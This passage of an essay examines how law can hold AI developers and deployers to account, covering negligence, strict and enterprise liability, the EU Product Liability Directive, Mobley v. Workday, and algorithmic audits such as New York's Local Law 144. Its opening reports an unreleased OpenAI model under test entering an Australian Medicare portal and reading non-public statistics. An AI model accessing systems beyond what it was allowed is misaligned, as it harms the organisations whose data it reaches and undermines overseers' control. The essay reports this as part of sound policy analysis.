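OpenAI itself answered for what its software did. On 18 June 2026 an unreleased model that the company was testing got into a portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and read non-public statistics. OpenAI learned of this in August and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a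 parliamentary committee in Sydney. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

Kwon said staff had not gone to ministers because they had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical people. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also says the company now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. The federal government has set up a task force, is considering whether the breach broke the law, and may make companies report such incidents.

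A parliamentary committee therefore questioned a senior executive 110 days after the breach, far sooner than anyone had to explain Robodebt. The committee can ask questions and criticise, but any penalty would have to come from elsewhere, and none had by the time of the hearing. It also depended on OpenAI for its information. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent its email.

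### Naming the person in advance

Thompson proposes to address the problem of many hands by appointing particular people, before the next failure, to monitor how an organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect this duty, we know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the result.

The UK does something similar in finance through its Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her, but they must show that she did not take reasonable steps for someone in her position to prevent it. An earlier version of the law would have made her prove that she did, but Parliament dropped that rule in 2016 before the regulators had applied it.

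The bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018 resembles the benefits office's purchase of a model. A sister company had built the system, and many customers lost access to their accounts when TSB moved them to it. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had not written the software, but the regulator found that he had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready.

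Under such a regime, the director of the benefits office would know before the model's first refusal that a forum could ask how she tested it. She would be answering for her own work, so she would not simply be a more senior moral crumple zone. But the regime requires only reasonable steps, so she might escape any penalty for the 200 refusals that a careful director would also have accepted. The bank's fine was about 600 times Abarca's, so the regime adds to the institution's liability rather than replacing it.

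Naming a responsible person helps only if she checks what she signs. The head of Morrison's department signed the Robodebt proposal but was wrong about the law because he relied on others. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the most effective safeguard would be a written opinion from an independent lawyer, attached to the proposal. A director could similarly be required to attach the results of an independent test on badly scanned letters.

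### A duty without the evidence

Even an office that accepts its legal duty to answer may be unable to say what happened. To reconstruct the refusal of the claim, the tribunal needs the scan as the model received it, the model version, its settings and the cut-off on that day, and the score it gave. The developer may have most of these records, and may have replaced that version months ago. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so running it again may not reproduce the refusal.

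The passenger's screenshot was the decisive evidence in the Moffatt case. Where evidence was missing, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, which means assuming that a party who withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation does so because it would not help. Air Canada offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A tribunal could treat the benefits office the same way if the office withheld its records. This would be harder to justify if the office never made any records, unless the law required it to keep them.

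The European Union's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be enough for a prompt appeal, but it would not have helped the victims of Robodebt, who waited more than four years for a court to rule on the scheme, while the department expected some of them to find payslips from 2010.

List supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record what a system sensed and its internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For the benefits model, the recording would show that the letter reached it as a grey smudge. To find out whether the smudge caused the refusal, someone would have to give the same version of the model a clean copy of the letter and compare the scores, so the office would have to keep the model as well as the recording.

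Records are not enough if nobody can afford to search them. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, partly with its own models. Neither a benefits office nor the claimant could afford that. The tribunal can still decide her claim afresh from the original letters and order the office to pay, without finding out why the model refused her. But if she wants to sue the developer for the loan and the late rent, and the law requires her to prove that it was careless, she will need evidence that perhaps only the developer has.

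## Can liability without fault hold developers to account?

If the claimant wants the developer to pay for her loan and late rent, she will usually have to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that she lost money as a result. Under strict liability she would still have to prove what caused her loss, but not that anyone was careless. Enterprise liability makes a business liable for the harms its activity typically causes, whoever inside the business was at fault.

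Strict and enterprise liability don't need a human decider, because they influence people long before anyone files a liability claim. A developer that expects to pay for wrong decisions has a reason to test its model on scanned letters during development. DeBardeleben objects that liability does not restrain the system at the moment of choice. This objection matters less for a model that scores disability claims, since its developer can test it in advance on thousands of claims like those it will score.

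### Finding the missing precaution

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if she skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

The benefits model gets 8% of 10,000 claims a year wrong, or 800 claims. Suppose each wrong decision costs €5,000, either to an applicant who misses out on the benefit or to the office that pays someone ineligible. The yearly harm is then €4 million. Badly scanned letters account for 400 of the errors. Suppose the developer could prevent all 400 by spending €1.5 million a year on better scan reading. This would avoid €2 million of harm a year, so by Hand's test the developer is negligent if it doesn't spend the money.

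A court can reach this conclusion only if someone tells it about the scans. The claimant's lawyer has to discover that the model ignores bad scans, that a remedy existed, and roughly what it would have cost. The developer knows all of this but has no reason to volunteer it. Other precautions are even harder to find. Perhaps the model would have made fewer mistakes if the developer had left one careless regional office's decisions out of the training data, but a lawyer is unlikely to think of that.

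Under strict liability, the developer has to look for precautions itself, because it pays for errors whether or not a court could have said how to avoid them.

### What the developer would spend

The table shows the developer's annual costs under different rules, in millions of euros. The costs with better scan reading include the €1.5 million the developer spends on it.

| Rule | Without better scan reading | With better scan reading | Cheaper for the developer |
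|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the court learns about the scans | 2.0 | 1.5 | Spend |
| Negligence, and the court does not | 0 | 1.5 | Don't spend |
| Strict liability, and everyone claims | 4.0 | 3.5 | Spend |
| Strict liability, and half of the victims claim | 2.0 | 2.5 | Don't spend |
| Strict liability, half claim, and damages are doubled | 4.0 | 3.5 | Spend |

The first row shows €2 million instead of €4 million because a negligent developer owes damages only for the errors that better scan reading would have prevented.

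If only half of the victims claim, better scan reading saves the developer €1 million in damages, which is less than it costs. The developer will spend the money only if more than three-quarters of victims claim. When half claim, doubling the damages makes up for the missing claims. In general, as the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998, the damages must equal the loss divided by the share of victims who claim.

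This works in theory, but half is optimistic. If only about 0.2% of the people harmed claimed against the developer, the same share that allegedly appeal against UnitedHealth's denials, the damages would have to be 500 times the loss, or €2.5 million for each claimant. No court would award this. Most European legal systems do not award punitive damages (damages beyond the loss), and in 2007 the US Supreme Court held that juries may not use them to punish a company directly for harm to people outside the case.

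Low claim rates also affect which errors a developer fixes. If applicants with lawyers claim and others don't, the developer saves more by correcting mistakes that affect people with lawyers. The government could avoid both problems by identifying everyone affected by a fault and paying them without waiting for claims, much as Australia did when it refunded Robodebt repayments.

### Using the model too much

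Shavell described another weakness of negligence in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents she causes, so she has no reason to consider them when deciding how far to drive. Courts examine how carefully she drove but rarely whether the trip was worth the risk.

Suppose the benefits office uses the model to recheck 10,000 existing recipients every year, which saves it €1.2 million. Even after the developer fixes the scans, the model gets 400 of these cases wrong, causing €2 million of harm. If the developer and the office have both taken every reasonable precaution, neither pays under a negligence rule, so the office goes ahead even though the harm exceeds the savings. If the office had to pay for every wrong decision, it might recheck people every three years, or only those whose condition is likely to have improved.

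Shavell noted that strict liability has the opposite problem with victims, who have less reason to limit their own risky activities if they will be compensated. A pedestrian, for example, might walk along busy roads more often. This matters little at the benefits office, since we don't want disabled people to apply less often.

But strict liability only for developers could discourage offices from using a better system. The officers make 1,500 errors a year when they decide alone, causing €7.5 million of harm. If developers must pay for every error but offices owe nothing to people whom careful officers wrongly refuse, the model's price will include the cost of its errors, while the officers' wages will not. The office might then keep the less accurate officers because they seem cheaper. Industry groups object more broadly. At a hearing described in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts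 unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned that Germany's plans for software liability could make products more expensive and endanger the country's position as a place to do business.

The fairer rule would be to make someone pay for wrong decisions whether an officer or a model made them.

### Making the enterprise pay

Employers already pay for much of the harm their staff do, but usually only if a member of staff did something wrong. A patient in England, for example, can sue the hospital instead of her doctor, but she still has to show that somebody was negligent. When a model makes a mistake that nobody could have noticed, there may have been no negligence.

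Enterprise liability removes this requirement. In 2019 the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed "manufacturer enterprise responsibility" for highly automated vehicles. Once such vehicles made up a quarter of those on the road, a fund paid for by manufacturers would cover injuries arising from the vehicles' operation, and victims would give up the right to sue the manufacturers. Nobody would have to work out whether the software or the passenger was at fault. Britain has a simpler arrangement under a 2018 law. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

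Abraham had proposed something similar for medicine with Paul Weiler in 1994, called enterprise liability, under which hospitals would be liable in place of their doctors. The argument is stronger now that hospitals buy diagnostic AI. The hospital chooses the system, decides how long a radiologist has for each scan, and can see patterns of error that the radiologist can't. It would also make sense to protect radiologists who overrule the AI from lawsuits, since mock jurors judged them harshly. When the Clinton administration considered enterprise liability in 1993, however, doctors opposed it, partly because they feared that hospitals which paid for doctors' mistakes would control how doctors practised.

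It isn't obvious whether the developer or the benefits office should be the enterprise that pays. The office chose the cut-off and scanned the letters, which is a reason to make it pay. But Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political pressure more than to costs, because they spend taxpayers' money and don't seek a profit. If he is right, the arithmetic above applies much better to the developer. Since applicants already know the office, it could compensate them and recover from the developer the cost of errors caused by the model.

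### Weil's proposal for the most dangerous systems

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants strict liability for the most capable AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares their development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. American law makes people pay for harm from "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great damage even when everyone is careful.

According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's work, current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Punitive damages matter to Weil because ordinary damages cannot deter disasters that would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, or that might leave nobody to sue. He would therefore charge developers for the risk of such disasters when something smaller goes wrong.

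Suppose an AI agent does €1 million of damage in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of doing €100 billion of damage instead. The expected cost of that risk was €100 million, so on this reasoning the developer should pay about €100 million on top of the €1 million. A court would have to estimate the chance of disaster, possibly without any data.

Weil accepts that developers might respond by preventing the small incidents that serve as warnings, without making a disaster much less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only if the cheapest further precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he also suggests compulsory insurance and putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and accepts that liability after the event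 must be combined with other policies.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability acts directly on developers who put other people at risk. His argument is most convincing for dangers that regulators don't yet understand well enough to write rules for, since a developer that has to pay for the harm has a reason to prevent it without waiting for a rule.

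His comparison with dynamite does not extend to the benefits model. The model does harm, but officers made the same kinds of mistakes before it was introduced, and more of them. The better argument for strict liability there is that claimants cannot prove negligence.

### When the developer cannot pay

Liability deters a company only up to the value of its assets. Shavell called this limit the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose the developer is worth €3 million. If it does nothing about the scans, it owes €4 million and goes bankrupt. If it spends €1.5 million on them, it has €1.5 million left, owes €2 million and still goes bankrupt. Strict liability gives it no reason to spend the money, and most of the victims will not receive full compensation.

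Compulsory insurance could help. An insurer that knew the model's error rate would charge the developer about €2 million less with the better scan reading, so spending the €1.5 million on it would save the developer money. This is one reason Weil favours compulsory insurance. Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

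But if the insurer can't tell a good model from a bad one and charges every developer the same premium, careless developers have no reason to improve. A fault in a widely used model can also produce claims from hundreds of customers at once, whereas car accidents mostly happen independently. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that insurers including Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no insurer would cover a model, compulsory insurance would in effect ban it. That might be right for a system that could cause a disaster, but it would be hard to justify for the benefits model.

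### What European law covers

The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. AI developers count as manufacturers, even if customers only use their systems over the internet. A benefits office could also count as a manufacturer if it built its own model or substantially modified someone else's.

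An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the developer was careless. The developer doesn't pay for every accident, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

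The directive addresses evidence that only the developer has. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows in a form that is easy to understand. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works, and the developer can try to rebut each presumption.

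It also rejects the excuse that Matthias made for the programmer of a learning machine. In the preamble, the European Union states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm caused by that behaviour. Matthias could reply that the programmer still doesn't deserve blame, but the victim would be compensated.

None of this helps the claimant whose benefit the office refused, because the directive covers only some kinds of harm.

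| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A diagnostic system misses a blood clot and the patient has a stroke | Yes, as personal injury |
| A chatbot leads a user to harm himself | Yes, as personal injury |
| An app destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, as loss of private data |
| A refused applicant borrows money to pay her rent | No, because the loss is purely financial |
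| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A refused applicant develops clinical depression | Perhaps, if she can show that the model was unsafe and caused it |

According to the preamble, privacy violations, discrimination and financial loss without injury or damage do not trigger liability by themselves. The directive would therefore not make the developer pay any of the €4 million or give it a reason to improve the scan reading. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* draws the same conclusion from an explanation by Germany's justice ministry, with the example of a language model that gives bad career advice.

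The claimant in the last row would face another difficulty. Courts must judge a product by its safety, not its fitness for use, so the developer could argue that a model that misjudges claims is inaccurate but not dangerous.

The rules also depend on national laws. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted theirs, twelve other countries had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. If a country is late, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive to sue a private company and has to use the existing national law.

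If the developer is bankrupt, countries may pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. Germany's federation of consumer organisations told the Bundestag hearing that an industry fund should be set up if cases show a need for one.

The United Kingdom may follow. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that proposes treating software and AI as products under the UK's strict liability rules. The commission expects to report in late 2027.

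A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in 2022, came closer to addressing the claimant's problem. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to prove that the fault caused the harm. It would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems. Because it built on national negligence law, it could have helped victims of discrimination wherever national law compensated them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

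The claimant is left with older rules. English and German courts rarely award damages for purely financial loss caused by negligence unless the parties had a contract or some other special relationship, and she had none with the developer. Data protection law could help her if the office broke it, for example by taking a solely automated decision that Article 22 did not allow. The GDPR covers financial loss, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the organisation responsible for the data must prove it was not at fault. But data protection law does not help her if the office complied with it and the model was simply wrong.

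### A vendor as its customers' agent

American employment law does compensate people for discrimination, and a case in California may extend this to developers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers, and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not apply to it.

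Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII* reports that, before ruling, the court asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a service that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges. If the employers did not know and the law did not cover the vendor, no one might be liable.

Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, let the main claims go ahead. The federal laws define an employer to include its agents, and employers cannot escape them by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Lin saw no reason to treat software that makes such decisions differently from a person who makes them. She rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency because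 he had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

She also dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but kept the claim of "disparate impact". Disparate impact law allows someone to sue over a practice that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody meant it to, so it does not require a prejudiced human decision-maker. An employer can still defend a practice that the job requires.

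*Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let most of an amended lawsuit against Workday proceed, including claims under California law about jobs outside the state. Workday denies the allegations and told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". No court has yet decided whether its software discriminated against anyone or how much it determined hiring decisions.

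Applied to benefits, Lin's reasoning would make the developer liable alongside the office if the office had in effect handed it the job of refusing people. But employment law doesn't cover benefits, and a refusal caused by a bad scan is not discrimination unless bad scans affect one group more than others. They might if, for example, older applicants' doctors still send letters on paper.

American legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting developers' liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. A few months earlier Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced the RISE Act, which would shield developers from lawsuits over errors made by AI tools that professionals such as doctors use, provided the developers published information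 about how their systems work. The professional would then be responsible for understanding the tool. That could turn doctors into the kind of crumple zone Elish describes, unless the published information is good enough for them to spot the errors.

Rhode Island legislators considered a bill in 2025 to make developers strictly liable to bystanders when a model did something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. California has enacted a narrower rule. Since January 2026, defendants there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that something else caused the harm.

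### What payment leaves out

If the law did cover financial loss and the developer's insurer sent the claimant €5,000, she could repay the loan, but she still would not know why the model refused her.

Strict liability can make it harder for her to find out. In a negligence trial the developer has to defend its conduct, so its engineers may have to say what they knew about the scans and why they did nothing. The jury in *Benavides v Tesla* could divide the fault because it heard evidence about what both the driver and the company had done. Under strict liability the developer's care is irrelevant, and a developer that accepts the claim can pay without giving evidence. The disclosure rules in the European directive don't change this, because they exist to help a claimant prove her case, and once the developer accepts the claim, she no longer has to. Many settlements also include a confidentiality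 clause.

On Kiener's account, the developer would still owe her an answer after it had paid.

Lawmakers could require each payment to come with an explanation of what the model got wrong and what the developer has changed since. This would add little to the cost of a payment, but the developer would have to investigate the error before explaining it. Someone independent would also have to check that the explanation was true, or it could be as unreliable as the reasons an officer writes after accepting the model's decision.

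## Can audits and impact assessments replace a human decider?

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of a system, or of an organisation's use of it, against a stated standard. Ideally an outsider carries it out, and the developer does not have to hire that outsider. An impact assessment is a forecast that an organisation writes before using a system, covering whom the system may harm and how the organisation will respond. People want a human decider partly because she might notice when decisions go wrong, but an auditor can find some faults that she would miss.

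### How an audit works

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its model wrongly refuses older applicants more often than younger ones. An audit of this question has six steps:

1. Someone sets a standard. Here it is that the model must not refuse eligible older applicants more often than eligible younger ones.
2. The office gives the auditor access to what she needs, including the original letters as well as the scans and scores.
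3. The auditor draws a random sample of claims.
4. She has officers decide those claims again from the original letters, without seeing the model's answers, and compares the results.
5. She writes a report on what she found and what she could not check.
6. Someone with power over the office acts on the report, for instance by ordering it to repair the model.

If the office picks the sample, it can leave out the claims with bad scans, and even the most careful test won't make up for that. The standard can also cover more than a comparison of error rates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for auditing hiring software that include how the employer manages the tool and assesses its risks.

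An impact assessment comes too early to test real decisions. In it, the office might predict that older applicants' letters will be harder to read and promise to send those letters to an officer. A year later, an auditor could check whether the prediction was right and whether the office kept its promise.

### What an officer cannot see

Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10% of eligible older applicants and 8% of eligible younger ones. The number of decisions an auditor must check in each group to detect this is

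n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level, which means the auditor would wrongly report a difference in one audit out of twenty if the groups were treated alike. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means she would detect the real difference in four audits out of five. At half an hour per file, checking 6,400 claims would take 3,200 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

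The claimant sees only one decision. An officer who handles 1,100 eligible applicants a year, half from each group, could expect the model to wrongly refuse about 55 older and 44 younger ones. Even if the model treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that wide in about one year out of four. The officer also does not know which refusals were wrong, since she would have corrected any errors she recognized.

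An individual officer's bias would be hard to detect, because no single officer decides enough claims to reveal a pattern. In this respect, a model that decides all the claims is easier to hold to a standard than the officers it replaced.

Even a whole year's claims may be too few to show whether an office wrongly refuses one group more often than another. In the earlier example, the office wrongly refused about 200 of roughly 5,600 eligible applicants, or 3.6%. If the rates were 4% for older applicants and 3.2% for younger ones, the auditor would need about 8,500 decisions per group, or three years of claims, to detect the difference reliably. An audit of a single year would miss it almost two times in three, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the office treats both groups equally. The developer could detect such a difference more reliably by pooling claims from all the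 offices that use its model.

Large faults are much easier to find. The model makes errors on 40% of the claims with badly scanned letters and about 4% of the others, and checking a few dozen claims of each kind would reveal this. But the auditor has to think of sorting the claims by scan quality, and she may never do so if the standard covers only age, sex and race.

### Checks before the first decision

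An organisation can audit a system before releasing it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a five-stage process for a company's own auditors. The auditors first scope the audit by reviewing what the product is for and whom it could harm. They then map the people involved, collect the documents the engineers should have produced, and test the system. Finally, they reflect on whether the remaining risks are acceptable and what the company should change.

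Internal auditors can see training data and early designs that a company would rarely show an outsider, and they can stop a bad product before it harms anyone. But they work for the company they audit. If they find that a benefits model cannot read scanned letters and managers release it anyway, the benefits office that uses it may never find out.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess automated decision systems before using them. It covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. Departments answer a questionnaire about the system, the decision and the people it affects, and their score places the system at one of four levels. From Level II upwards, a qualified expert must review the system, and at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. Departments publish the completed assessments, and the Treasury Board,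 which oversees the departments, can act if they ignore the rules.

Canada therefore uses the assessment to decide where it needs a human decider. But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and reporting enough safeguards lowers its score by 15%. That reduction would move an office that scores 58% from Level III to Level II, where the model may decide without an officer. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards work, but the office gets it before anyone has seen them work on real claims.

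Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a similar forecast from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it will affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the result to a national supervisory authority. The amendment that postponed the Act's other duties for high-risk systems also postponed this one, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions. As adopted in 2024, the Act set EU-wide maximum fines for breaking Article 26, on oversight by deployers, but not Article 27, so any penalty for breaking Article 27 depends on national law.

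### New York's experience

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties starting at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

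Under Local Law 144, the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group the tool selects most often. If the tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law imposes no legal obligation on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

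The ratio also doesn't measure whether the people the tool rejected were qualified. At the benefits office, the model approves 90% of eligible older applicants and 92% of eligible younger ones. The ratio is 0.98, close to parity, even though the model wrongly refuses eligible older applicants a quarter more often than younger ones (10% versus 8%).

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

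The rules leave much of the method to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how to get access, or how to interpret the findings. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list unreliable data among the problems they met. They sell software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in improving them.

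Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* (2024) that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs, since it lets employers judge this for themselves. An outsider cannot tell these cases from violations.

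In December 2025 the New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforces Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by the compliance site RiskTemplate. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the review's recommendations.

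The city's oversight of its own AI use has a similar weakness. It relies on agencies to report which tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article on another of the comptroller's reports. Auditors cannot test a benefits model they don't know about.

### Three state laws and an accord

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, it requires audits of developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must also write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California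 and New York require similar plans but do not require audits of them.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives a developer's auditor access to all the materials she reasonably needs. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may limit her notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee may not depend on the result. She must report any material departures from the law, with the reasons for them, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of her report within 30 days.

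Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law also applies only to catastrophes, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. It does not cover wrongful refusals of benefits, however many there are.

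California's SB 813, enacted on 9 September 2026, instructs a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under the state's standards is relevant in court but does not decide the case.

The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law must register first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or seek a job with a company while auditing it. They must disclose what they could not examine and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney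 General. But the audit report goes to the company that ordered it, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that ignored its auditor might face public criticism, but the accord alone would give no one grounds to take the company to court.

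| Regime | What it requires | From | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Federal departments assess automated decision systems before use | April 2020 | Treasury Board |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies assess the effects of high-risk systems on people's rights | December 2027 | National supervisory authorities |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers have hiring tools audited each year and publish a summary | July 2023 | City's worker protection department, if there is no valid audit or notice |
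| Illinois, SB 315 | The largest AI developers have their compliance audited each year | January 2028 | State Attorney General |
| California, SB 813 | Nothing of companies; the state sets criteria for verification organisations | Criteria by January 2028 | Courts, as evidence |
| California, AB 1405 | Auditors register and stay independent | January 2029 | State agency, against the auditor |
| White House Accord | Six companies promise controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Signed September 2026 | Nobody with legal power under the accord |

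### Who checks the auditor?

In most of these regimes the company chooses and pays its auditor. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues reported an experiment that tested changes to this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, checked some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and their factories went on to pollute less.

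The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change helped. Illinois and California prohibit fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. The threat of removal from California's register discourages leniency only if someone notices a bad audit. A benefits office could go further by paying into a fund that the ombudsman uses to hire the auditor.

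Registered auditors still need to know what to look for. A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, according to the Citizen Portal summary of the hearing. A supporter compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. The Chamber's point is fair for 2026, but California has time to address it. Under SB 813, working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify standards, and auditors need not register until 2029.

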